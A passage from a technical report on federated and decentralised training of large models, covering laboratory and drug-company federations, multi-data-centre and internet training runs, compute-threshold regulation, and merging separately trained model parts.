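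Small quorums also conflict with privacy. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, shows the aggregator only the sum of several updates. With a quorum of one, the sum is a single site's update and the protocol hides nothing. FedAsync has the same problem because it applies each update separately, whereas FedBuff can set a minimum group size. The timing of updates can also reveal something about a site. Sites that report more often reveal more about their data, so the federation has to track each site's exposure separately. Kotevska and colleagues consider the most consequential open systems problem in the field to be asynchronous training that handles both convergence and this privacy accounting.

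For a small group of institutions, a fixed timetable with a deadline, as in FedQueue, is probably a better starting point than a quorum of one. It gives every site a predictable chance to contribute, keeps late work and lets the federation skip a model update when too few sites have reported. Moving to cloud machines would remove the batch queues but not the need for such rules. Kotevska and colleagues note that cloud sites are still not always available, and that the least available one still determines when a synchronous round ends.

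Institutions can also leave permanently because a contract ends or a regulator objects. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps a place open for a missing learner, on the assumption that it will return. A federation has to decide before training starts whether a departing site's past contributions may stay in the shared model, since removing them later could mean retraining from a checkpoint saved before the site joined.

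## Joint training and fine-tuning by separate institutions

By late 2026, separate institutions had jointly trained or fine-tuned large models on four US supercomputers, at three nuclear security laboratories and inside five drug companies. The supercomputer run used public data, so it was mainly a test of the technical setup. The laboratories and drug companies went on to use data they could not pool. Their experience is more useful to other institutions but harder for outsiders to check.

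### Chemistry on four supercomputers

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open language model, across Aurora, Polaris, Frontier and Perlmutter. The chemistry examples came from SMolInstruct, a public set of 3.3 million questions and answers, which the researchers split by task to imitate institutions with different specialities. An Argonne cluster without GPUs averaged the weights.

Each of the four machines had 64 nodes reserved, but one node failed, so 1,788 GPUs took part. The researchers set each machine's number of local steps based on its measured speed, so that all four would finish each 40-minute round together. Over the eight rounds, the loss on test questions from all the tasks fell from 1.39 to 0.37. If this is the usual average loss per token, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 25% to 69%. The loss doesn't measure how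 many questions the model would answer correctly, since one wrong character can turn a formula into a different molecule.

Aurora processed 2,100 examples a second and Polaris 250, partly because Aurora had three times as many GPUs and partly because of the memory on each one. The model's 14 GB of weights come with another 14 GB of gradients, and the optimiser's running averages need even more. DeepSpeed, the training software, can divide this load among the GPUs in two ways that matter here:

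- ZeRO-1 divides only the optimiser's data. Each GPU keeps all the weights and gradients, which fill 28 GB, and can compute a whole step before it has to exchange gradients.
- ZeRO-3 divides the weights and gradients too. Each GPU has to fetch the weights of a layer from the other GPUs before it can use them, so it spends much more time communicating.

ZeRO-1 would leave only 12 GB for everything else on a 40 GB GPU, so Polaris and the 40 GB part of Perlmutter had to use ZeRO-3. The GPUs with 64 or 80 GB used ZeRO-1. The eight-round run used Perlmutter's slower 40 GB GPUs.

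These speeds also affected how many times each machine repeated its own data. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that training filled the whole 40 minutes, so the true figures would be somewhat lower.

| Machine | Tasks | Training examples | Examples per second | Passes through its data per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Chemical reactions | 1,925,903 | 2,100 | 2.6 |
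| Perlmutter | Converting names and formulas | 1,217,627 | 250 | 0.5 |
| Frontier | Describing molecules | 120,565 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Polaris | Predicting properties such as toxicity | 78,319 | 250 | 8 |

Frontier could have gone through its examples up to 160 times in eight rounds, which encourages a model to memorise them and drift from the other models. Perlmutter's local model had the lowest loss of the four on the full test. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because converting between chemical names draws on broad knowledge of molecules. Perlmutter's slow GPUs may also have helped, because a model that sees only half of its data in a round has less chance to drift.

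Li and colleagues compared the global model only with the local ones, which it always beat, and not with a model trained centrally on all the data. The data are public, so central training was possible, and it would have taken little compute. At its measured speed, Aurora's share of the run could have processed all 3.3 million examples in about 27 minutes, or 12 times over in the time the eight rounds took. Without that comparison, the results don't show how much federation reduced quality.

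The researchers' smaller experiment in ordinary queues also raises doubts about whether the large run needed so much hardware. With 56 GPUs, federated averaging reached a loss of 0.45 in 4.7 hours, while the large run used 32 times as many GPUs and reached 0.37 in a little over five hours. Large reservations helped show what breaks at that scale, but they did little to improve results on this task.

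### Chandler, a model from three weapons laboratories

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built a joint model called Chandler. They started from Meta's open Llama 3 models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them on new text.

Before using restricted data, the team practiced on about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers from the arXiv preprint server, all newer than the Llama models' training data (Carlson, 2026, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*). They split the papers evenly among the three laboratories. Because the papers were public, the researchers could also train one model on the whole set and compare it with the federated model.

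Each laboratory runs a client program on a login node, the computer through which users reach a supercomputer. The client submits a training job to the laboratory's own scheduler. When the job ends, the client sends the new weights to a server at Sandia through an encrypted SSH tunnel. The public-data runs took eight such rounds to go through the papers twice.

Carlson gives the following training times in hours:

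| Model | One site with all the papers | Sandia alone with its third | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 | 7 | 11 |
| 8 billion parameters | 45 | 15 | 28 |
| 70 billion parameters | 38 | 12 | In progress |

If each site used as many chips as the single-site runs, a federation without overhead would have finished in a third of the time, or about 7 and 15 hours. The actual runs took 1.7 and 1.9 times as long. On the same assumption, the 8-billion-parameter model would have needed about 336 chip-hours instead of 180. Carlson notes that the federated times can include waiting in queues, so they don't isolate the time spent exchanging weights. The timed runs used two machines at Sandia and one at Livermore, and none at Los Alamos.

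The public papers were meant to show whether the federated model was as good as the one trained on all the data. Carlson gives no quality scores for either model, so the trial shows that the laboratories can run the system but not what they gain from it. He reports that reinforcement learning, with another language model judging the answers, improved the model but at a much higher training cost.

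The 70-billion-parameter model is the most relevant to larger-scale training, but its federated run was still unfinished in Carlson's 2026 slides. On a single machine, AMD's MI300A chips each processed 638 tokens a second with this model, compared with 391 for Nvidia's H100s. Memory probably explains much of this gap too. The MI300A has 128 GB and the H100 has 80 GB, so the researchers had to split the model across several H100s in a way the MI300A run did not need.

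Kotevska and colleagues report that the laboratories have since moved the workflow to larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and trained models there on proprietary data from all three sites. The workflow is therefore one of the few federations of large language models in real use. Nobody outside the laboratories can reproduce the classified runs. Carlson notes that the real data are less evenly spread than the public papers. Averaging might therefore work less well on the real data.

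### Fitting the average into memory

Memory on the server was the first bottleneck. Kotevska and colleagues put one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model at about 130 GB "in 32-bit precision", and Carlson gives the same figure. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so a 32-bit copy would take 280 GB. The published size fits 16-bit numbers, which take 140 GB, or about 130 in the binary gigabytes that computers often display.

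The mistake matters when buying a server, because holding the global model and the updates from three sites takes 560 GB in 16-bit precision and 1,120 GB in 32-bit. A login node is poorly suited to this work because its memory is limited and may be shared with hundreds of other users.

The team also tried swarm learning, in which a randomly chosen site averages the models in each round and the server only coordinates. This removes the need for a powerful central server, but every site must have enough memory to do the averaging. The laboratories went back to central averaging for the larger models.

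The solution was to average the models one piece at a time instead of holding them whole in memory. This works because the server needs only the matching number from each site to average a weight. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80 layers of about 1.75 GB each in 16-bit precision, so a server that averages layer by layer could hold the global layer and three updates in about 7 GB.

Laboratory staff and the developers of the federated software built several improvements of this kind. File-based streaming passes the weights through the disk in pieces. Native tensor transfer sends the weights in the format the training software already uses, which avoids making a converted copy. Message quantisation mainly reduces traffic. According to Carlson, memory is no longer a bottleneck.

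Failed connections are now a bigger concern. The server and clients do useful work for only a small share of a run but have to stay synchronized throughout, which Carlson identifies as a source of failures at large scale. The software also has to save the state of the whole federation, including the current round and which updates have arrived. If it saves only the weights at each site, the team may have to restart a run from the beginning.

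### FLARE, Flower and APPFL

Institutions rarely write this coordinating software themselves. A federated framework connects the sites, sends out the model, collects and combines the updates, and keeps track of the rounds, while a separate library does the training. The laboratories tried three open-source frameworks:

- NVIDIA FLARE has a programmable controller that decides how the server and sites interact. According to *NVIDIA FLARE* (2022), it works with any training library and tolerates unstable internet connections.
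- Flower, which the company Flower Labs develops, has a broad range of extensions, including one for brain research.
- APPFL, which Argonne leads, works with Globus and ran the four-supercomputer experiment. Users can swap its modules for scheduling, privacy and compression.

FLARE, Flower and APPFL all struggled at first with the size of language models. Carlson reports that his team used FLARE for most of its work and that Flower and APPFL were still somewhat slow at moving weights, though their developers responded quickly to problems. He gives no measured speeds, and the evaluation was still under way, so his report is one team's experience rather than a benchmark. A group that already has Globus installed at every site might reasonably choose APPFL.

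No framework hides all the differences between sites. Li, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Experiences Building Enterprise-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning to Power AI for Science*, point out that Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips each use their own communication library. The same operation can be orders of magnitude slower on one platform than on another. They also found that many frameworks require substantial code changes when a project moves from a simulation on one machine to real sites. They recommend an intermediate step in which the sites test their connections, schedulers and data loading on a small public or synthetic dataset.

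### Five drug companies and OpenFold3

OpenFold3 is an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules attached to them. Drug designers use such models to predict how a candidate drug will sit on its target. The main public archive has more than 240,000 structures, but *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, from Apheris, the company that runs the federation, reports that only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug. In a Nature interview excerpted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, John Karanicolas, head of computational drug discovery at AbbVie, said his company's internal data are exactly what the public archive lacks.

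AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda fine-tuned OpenFold3 on 20,167 private structures. Apheris's *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the run. Each company had 16 H100 GPUs in its own environment for nearly a month. After every ten optimiser steps, it sent an update of about 2 GB to be averaged with the others. The connection was limited to "10 mb/s". At 10 megabytes per second, an update would take over three minutes to send. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 27 minutes, which doesn't fit Apheris's description of rounds lasting a few minutes.

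The companies chose to wait for one another in every round so that each would contribute equally. At 24 seconds a round, one slow site could hold up 80 reserved GPUs for more than three hours over 500 rounds. Apheris therefore let a company join a training cycle only after its machines, software and security approvals were ready. A company that missed the start had to wait for the next cycle.

To prepare the data, the companies also agreed on a common format, quality thresholds and a way to choose test structures without seeing one another's data. If one company trained on a structure that closely resembled another's test case, the test would overstate how well the model handled new problems. Each company ran the checks on its own data.

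Apheris also found a memory leak during preparatory tests. Software that FLARE used to package the weights failed to release some memory after each round, and the operating system eventually shut the aggregator down. Apheris contributed a fix to the open-source project. The fault appeared only after many rounds, so a short pilot might have missed it.

The companies evaluated the models on 1,056 private structures held out of training. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the share of predictions with a high-quality interface between protein and drug rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share that placed the drug molecule correctly, within 0.2 nanometres, rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. Apheris puts the lead over the strongest public model at 11 points for interfaces, and gives the lead for placement as 10 points in some places and 11 in others. With about 1,000 test cases, chance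 would typically move each score by no more than three points, although similar structures from the same drug programme would increase the uncertainty.

Much of the gain over the original model could have come simply from tuning on drug data, which each company could do alone. Apheris reports that the federated model also beat every model tuned on one company's data, but it gives no scores for those models in these accounts. The size of the advantage from joining is therefore unclear, and it may differ between companies. Inc. Russia repeats the claim, also without scores, and notes that the work has not been peer-reviewed and that independent researchers cannot freely test the model.

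Apheris has also reported that, with the right settings, federated training can match centralised training. It ran the experiments with OpenFold3 and a similar model, Boltz-1, on a single cloud platform. The results support the choice of algorithm, but the experiments did not include the differences between five companies' data.

AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have joined AstraZeneca in a second federation, which will predict how tightly molecules bind to proteins. According to Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*, training was to begin in September 2026, with models expected in early 2027. The data will include many molecules that failed to bind, which companies rarely publish. Three of the original five companies are continuing, which suggests that they found the first model worth the effort, since they can test it on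 their own projects. The other two, Astex and Takeda, are not among the four founders of the new project.

### Why pilots stall

A pilot can succeed with a few willing sites, custom scripts and approvals by email, but a lasting federation needs more. Kotevska and colleagues adapt a checklist of five domains in which a federation should show evidence of readiness before it grows. They treat a gap in any domain as something to fix or as a reason not to expand yet.

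| Domain | What the federation should have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and value | A narrow question, confirmed data at each site and a success threshold agreed in advance | A target score on the drug companies' test structures |
| Agreements and approvals | Someone accountable for operations, a path to approval and terms of collaboration | The weapons laboratories' single memorandum on data management and weight transfers |
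| Data fitness | Consistent, checked and versioned data | The drug companies' common format and local checks |
| Risk and justification | A list of threats and a reason for each protection | A review of what the weights might reveal before a laboratory releases them |
| Run and recover | Monitoring, reproducible software and a way to restart | Saving the state of the whole federation |

Getting agreements and approvals is often the slowest step in regulated fields. The four supercomputers shared public data and belonged to one government department, so their run barely tested this step. The weapons laboratories needed an agreement, but they all answer to one agency, which also paid for the project. The drug companies are competitors and relied on a neutral party, Apheris, to arrange the contracts and operate the server.

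Apheris advertises that the project took less than ten weeks. On its network page, the company counts from the first training run to the finished model, but elsewhere it counts from the signing of the contract and says the software was ready at all five companies two weeks later. Neither count includes the time needed to persuade the companies and negotiate terms. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* dates the announcement of the partnership to 1 October 2025, nearly a year before the wider press coverage of the results.

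Incentives can stall a federation even when the contracts are ready. Kotevska and colleagues describe a mismatch between lead researchers, who want to use data, and the custodians responsible for it. A custodian takes the blame if data leaks and may get no credit for a better model. They report that data sharing tends to depend more on personal connections than on written policy.

Companies also struggle to estimate the benefit in advance, as Dobson and Roehm (2024) acknowledged in *Federated data collaboration in BioPharma leveraging NVIDIA FLARE and BioNeMo*. A company can measure what its own data add to a model but not what its competitors' data would add. A small joint trial would show this, but it may need nearly the same legal and security approvals as the full project. Another problem is that the company with the best data improves its rivals' models more than they improve its own.

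The drug companies' terms reduce this problem but don't remove it. The weights belong to the companies that took part, so a competitor can't stay out and still get the model. Each company also controls which computations may run on its data. A federation could go further by testing the model on each member's data and adjusting that member's fees or share of the computing cost to match its gain.

### Hospitals in the cloud

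Federations of hospitals usually run on rented cloud machines and have to satisfy health-privacy laws, not just a computing centre's security policies. Kotevska and colleagues compare the supercomputer projects with two such efforts: NeuroFL, a brain research platform from the Ontario Brain Institute, and a group of commercial deployments.

Running in the cloud eliminates the batch queues. It also eliminates the memory shortage, because an overloaded aggregator can move to a larger machine. But a larger machine would only have delayed the crash from the memory leak that Apheris found.

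Sites still drop out during a run, but Kotevska and colleagues found that problems with contracts, approvals and incentives were most pronounced in these regulated settings. A federation that includes hospitals in Ontario and the United States must comply with both Ontario's health-privacy law and the US one, HIPAA, and each hospital's lawyers may need to approve the same software separately. Settling the approval process before renting GPUs would probably save such a group more time than a faster training method.

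## How large a training run spread over distant sites can be

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For a language model this is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, because each parameter needs about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to compute the gradient. The weapons laboratories' trial with public papers used a model with 70 billion parameters and made two passes over 2 billion tokens, which comes to about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, xAI's flagship model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 300,000 times as much.

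Two kinds of dispersed run might approach that size. A company can link its own large data centres, and is limited mainly by electricity and network engineering. Independent participants can pool machines over the internet, where slow connections and a shortage of participants matter more.

### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines an extreme case for a single company. On current trends, the largest training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can produce. Epoch's plan spreads such a cluster over 23 sites in the eastern United States (a dozen in its summary), joined in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre. About 3.7 million GPUs would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them to process each token, and trains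 on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites synchronise at every step, so the plan does not rely on DiLoCo.

The case for spreading a training run over distant sites starts with the limited power available at any one place. The most spare capacity Epoch found at a single gas plant was about 800 megawatts, in Maryland. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said some sites could support one gigawatt but five gigawatts would take work. However, the developer Crusoe says a campus under construction in Wyoming can grow from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts.

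The dispersed plan also has little margin. The spare capacity at Epoch's 23 plants totals 10.03 gigawatts, so every plant would have to give up all of it, and Epoch concedes that these plants probably would not. Many of them have spare capacity because they run mainly at peak demand, and data centres would have to cut their consumption at those times. Epoch also reports that grid connection requests above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. All 23 sites are above that size, so splitting the cluster would not by itself avoid the wait.

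The tolerable distance between sites depends on how long each training step lasts. Extrapolating from published research, Epoch estimates that the run could use batches of 1.1 billion tokens before larger ones stopped helping much. At that size, the run would take 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch allows about 5% of each step, or a quarter of a second, for exchanging gradients. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre, and the switches add almost no delay.

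The batch size is the weakest part of this calculation. DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch uses for comparison, had batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, each step would last 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would lengthen the run by about 80% unless the sites could keep computing during the exchange. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the signal delay between sites would add 9%.

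The same assumption matters inside one data centre. Epoch AI's earlier *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* put the limit for an efficient three-month run at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the size of the 10-gigawatt run. If batches can grow as fast as one study suggests, the limit rises to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. A company that had to keep its batches small could synchronise less often, as DiLoCo does, and accept some loss of quality.

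At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits, so sending it in 0.19 seconds would take links that carry 6 petabits per second in each direction. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of GPUs.

The itemised costs leave out the optical transceivers that each link needs at both ends. The ring would use about 345,000, which at an assumed $10,000 each would add $3.5 billion. That is more than eight times Epoch's whole network budget but under 2% of the cost of the buildings and GPUs. Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis also said, in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data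 centres. Epoch therefore probably underestimates the network's cost, but its claim that the network is a small share of the total still holds.

Reliability is a bigger worry than cost. Synchronous training needs every site running, and if each of the 23 is independently available 99% of the time, all of them are available together only 79% of the time. At 95% each, this falls to 31%. Epoch lists extra points of failure as a disadvantage, but its estimate of at most five extra days of training does not include them. A working system would have to drop a failed site and continue with a smaller batch.

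Epoch AI concludes that the run is technically feasible and that developers will probably enlarge single sites first. One campus is simpler to operate and can support any future training method, including those that need constant communication. Epoch expects companies to turn to dispersed clusters when they cannot get enough power in one place, and to prefer them above 10 gigawatts.

### What the large companies have disclosed

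Google and OpenAI have both trained leading models in more than one data centre. According to Epoch, Google split Gemini 2.5 between buildings that were close together. Kryś and colleagues note that the exact distances between sites are not public for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or Google's Gemini 1.5. These runs therefore show that training across data centres works commercially, but not that it works over thousands of kilometres.

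In May 2025 NVIDIA tested training over a longer distance, using a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centres 1,000 km apart. The distance was a fifth of the length of Epoch's ring, and the test used two sites instead of 23 and a model about 200 times smaller.

Microsoft has announced the most ambitious network, with which it plans to join large data centres in different regions so that they can train together. One of them is its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Microsoft expects to draw several gigawatts. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in a 2025 keynote that the network carries up to 400 terabits per second. Epoch's ring would need 15 times that on every link, so Microsoft would have to train a smaller model, compress its gradients or exchange them less often. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo exchanges updates less often, but its published tests stopped at 9 billion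 parameters.

### The largest runs over the internet

The table lists four runs in which participants trained a model from scratch over the internet. The FLOP figures are estimates from the formula above. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Links | FLOP | Comparison with centralised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved nodes of 8 GPUs | Typical internet speeds | 6 × 10^22 | MMLU 32.7%; Llama 2 7B scored 41.7% |
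| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | MMLU 24.2%; Llama 2 7B scored 41.7% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 in all, about 17 at a time | Reported as 500 Mb/s down, 110 up | 4.8 × 10^23 | MMLU 67.1%; Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 nodes, joining and leaving | At least 200 Mbit/s | 2.6 × 10^22 | Loss close to a centralised reference run |

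Covenant-72B is the largest of these, and anyone with the hardware could join without approval. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each participant trains for 20 minutes, compresses its update about 146-fold and uploads it to cloud storage, where the others collect it. The model beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU but scored lower on some other tests, such as the common-sense test HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%).

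That comparison somewhat favours the method, because Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and Covenant AI had newer, better-filtered web text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the data and training recipes differ, and they did not train a 72-billion-parameter model centrally on the same data. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a little old-fashioned in 2026. The Pluralis run has a better control, because Avraham and colleagues compared it throughout with a centralised reference, but its model is one-eighth the size.

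The participants in Covenant-72B were also better equipped than "open to anyone" suggests. Lidin and colleagues expected each to have at least eight B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Test* (2026) describes contributors with commodity GPUs on home connections.

The reported link speeds also look wrong. With the published compression settings, each update is about 2 GB, so a participant that collects 16 other updates downloads about 32 GB per round. At the reported 500 megabits per second, this would take more than eight minutes, yet Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds for all communication. Their timing fits 500 megabytes per second (4 gigabits per second), which is far faster than most home connections. At 500 megabits per second, participants would have spent about 70% of their time computing instead of the reported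 94.5%.

The table leaves out one larger claim. 0G Labs (2026) said in a press release that in July 2025 it had trained the largest decentralised model on record, with 107 billion parameters. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying work, which was an emulation on 160 GPUs with connections slowed to 1 gigabit per second in software. Training ran for 4,000 steps and reached a loss of 4.20, compared with 3.90 without compression or delays. Both losses are high enough to show that the model had barely begun to learn. At the measured 3,728 tokens a second, training on as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on would take more than nine years. The experiment is useful evidence about compression on slow links, but it did not produce a finished model. 0G Labs said in March 2026 that it had begun to retrain the model publicly.

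### How far internet runs could grow

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. The gap to the newest centralised models is probably wider, since Grok 4 is more than a year old. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

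Recent runs have grown more slowly than that. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest run grew about 8-fold in 16 months, or roughly 5-fold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but at that rate the gap would not close.

Epoch does not expect the catch-up to happen this decade either, because participants would have to supply too much hardware. Epoch compares AI training with two earlier networks. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's machines are worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

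The volunteer figure is generous, since it assumes that every machine trains at full speed. At the 30% efficiency that Epoch assumes for data centres, the total falls to about 6 × 10^24. Kryś and colleagues add that protein simulation is a very different workload from AI training, so the raw counts do not apply directly to training.

Today's networks are also further behind the largest data centres than Epoch's figures suggest. Epoch puts the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than those data centres. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 7 × 10^16, which is more than 4,000 times slower.

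Epoch is more optimistic about bandwidth. It calculates that, with stronger compression, INTELLECT-1's design could support a model 8 times larger, trained with 64 times the compute, and that exchanging updates during training would allow another 4-fold increase in compute. The resulting run would use about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Nobody has tested all these methods together at that scale.

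More participants also make training less efficient. Epoch estimates, by extrapolating from DiLoCo results with up to eight copies of the model, that a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times the compute of a centralised one. In Covenant-72B, every participant downloads every selected update, so traffic per participant grows with the number of updates selected. Lidin and colleagues capped each round at 20 contributors. A run with 1,000 contributors per round would need another way to combine the updates.

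Most people don't have enough memory to take part in such a run. A participant that holds the whole model needs room for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's two running averages. At four bytes per number, these take about 1.2 terabytes for a model with 72 billion parameters and 16 terabytes for one with a trillion.

Pluralis-8B uses model parallelism to avoid the problem. Each participant holds only one of the model's seven stages, so the participants have to communicate constantly. Avraham and colleagues compress these messages about a hundredfold but still require 200 megabits per second and a round trip of at most 80 milliseconds. Epoch estimates that a typical home upload speed is 60 megabits per second. The 80-millisecond limit also allows at most 8,000 km of fibre between participants, so they cannot be spread across the whole world. The run processed 63% as many tokens per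 unit of computing power as a centralised run.

This problem is smaller for larger models. As a model's layers get wider, the messages between stages grow in proportion to the width, but the computation grows with the square of the width, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

Participants also need a reason to stay. Covenant AI rewarded contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain network, and released the model under an open licence, so non-contributors could also use it for free. The rewards were not always enough, and Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule when participation fell below their plan.

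Covenant AI left Bittensor within about six weeks of announcing the model, according to BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain services. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans to train a trillion-parameter model on the same network. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 250 times as much as Covenant-72B.

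Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the best, is better suited to training over the internet than pretraining is. Participants can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow links matter less. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model.

### Laws that count compute

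The EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to a model's cumulative training compute, so spreading a run over several sites doesn't lower the total. The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the model or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. If one company trains a model in 23 data centres, it is clearly the provider and can add up the compute from its own records.

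Internet runs are harder to classify. Covenant AI is the natural provider of its model because it published the model under its own name. Anyone can estimate the run's total from the published sizes, and it was 21 times below the threshold. Pluralis Research would be the obvious provider of Pluralis-8B because the company admitted participants and monitored the run. But Avraham and colleagues want contributors to own a model collectively, with no participant ever holding all the weights. If a future project had no such company and its contributors sold access jointly, it would be unclear who had put the model on the market or who had to report its size.

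Kryś and colleagues worry more about deliberate evasion. They describe "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies to avoid detection. Regulators could look for groups of machines that exchange large amounts of data, but no single cloud company sees the whole pattern. Infrequent synchronisation makes the pattern harder to spot. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen or vary the interval.

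Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, even across many sites, so governments have few companies to watch. Large data centres and the construction of fibre between them are hard to hide. Cloud companies already collect data on customers' usage, and governments could have them share it.

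The two sides are partly talking about runs of different sizes. At the Covenant run's speed per B200, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 2,200 of these GPUs. A developer could rent 220 from each of ten cloud companies without any single order standing out. A run the size of Grok 4 would take about 110,000, which would be far harder to assemble unnoticed. The alarmed view is therefore stronger for runs near the threshold, and the sceptical view for those at the frontier. Both sides see information sharing between cloud companies as the way to catch a split run.

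Kryś and colleagues agree that the largest companies will probably keep their lead and that chip export controls still matter. Transformer warns that reinforcement learning could weaken the sceptics' case, because it needs less communication and may not require large sites or new fibre.

The internet runs of 2026 were easy to detect because they advertised for participants and published their progress. Stopping a run against its participants' will is harder, and Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer run would have no obvious point at which to intervene. The 2026 runs did have such points. Participants in Pluralis-8B needed short-lived credentials from a single service, so its operator could remove them by refusing to renew their credentials. Covenant-72B depended on storage from one company, Cloudflare, to pass updates between participants.

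## Combining parts of a model that were trained separately

Joint rounds require every site to follow a common timetable for the whole run. Alternatively, each data owner can train a part of the model alone, and a host can combine the parts once. A laboratory can then train whenever its queue allows, and a slow partner delays only its own part. But the sites cannot correct one another during training, so nothing limits client drift until the host combines the parts.

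### Adapters and averaged weights

A low-rank adapter is a small correction to a model whose weights stay frozen. For each table of weights W, the owner trains two thin tables, B and A, shaped like those in low-rank compression, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. The rank r sets the adapter's size. Anyone who already has the base model needs only A and B to use the adapted version.

Averaging adapters' A tables and B tables separately does not give the average correction. Suppose each table is a single number, with A = B = 1 at one site and A = B = −1 at another. Both sites have the correction BA = 1, but the average A and the average B are both 0, so the merged correction is 0. The host can average the products instead, but storing the result exactly takes a higher rank. It can also keep the adapters separate and load one for each task, but then a question that needs two members' knowledge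 gets only one member's adapter.

In whole-weight merging, each site trains a full copy of the same model and the host averages the copies. This is federated averaging with a single, very long round, and it works only while the copies stay close to one another. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter model with an average score of 31.3 over seven kinds of task, and trained separate copies for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Averaging copies that had gone through only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the score to 36.9. When the mathematics and code copies had first continued pretraining on large specialist datasets, the merged model barely worked, scoring 6.5.

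### How FlexOlmo joins experts

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward part, which processes one token at a time. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward parts, called experts, side by side in each layer, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on pooled data. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lets data owners train them apart. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe the following steps:

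1. The organisers train a public model, which serves as the anchor. Theirs had 7 billion parameters and took 512 H100 GPUs three days on 1 trillion tokens of web text.
2. Each owner sets up two copies of the anchor's feed-forward parts as a two-expert model. It freezes one copy and the attention layers, and trains the other copy on its closed data for 50 billion tokens.
3. The owner also trains a router vector, r_i, for its expert. The vector starts as the average embedding (a numerical summary) of 1,000 of the owner's documents. The expert's score for a token x is r_i · x, which is higher for tokens that resemble the owner's data.
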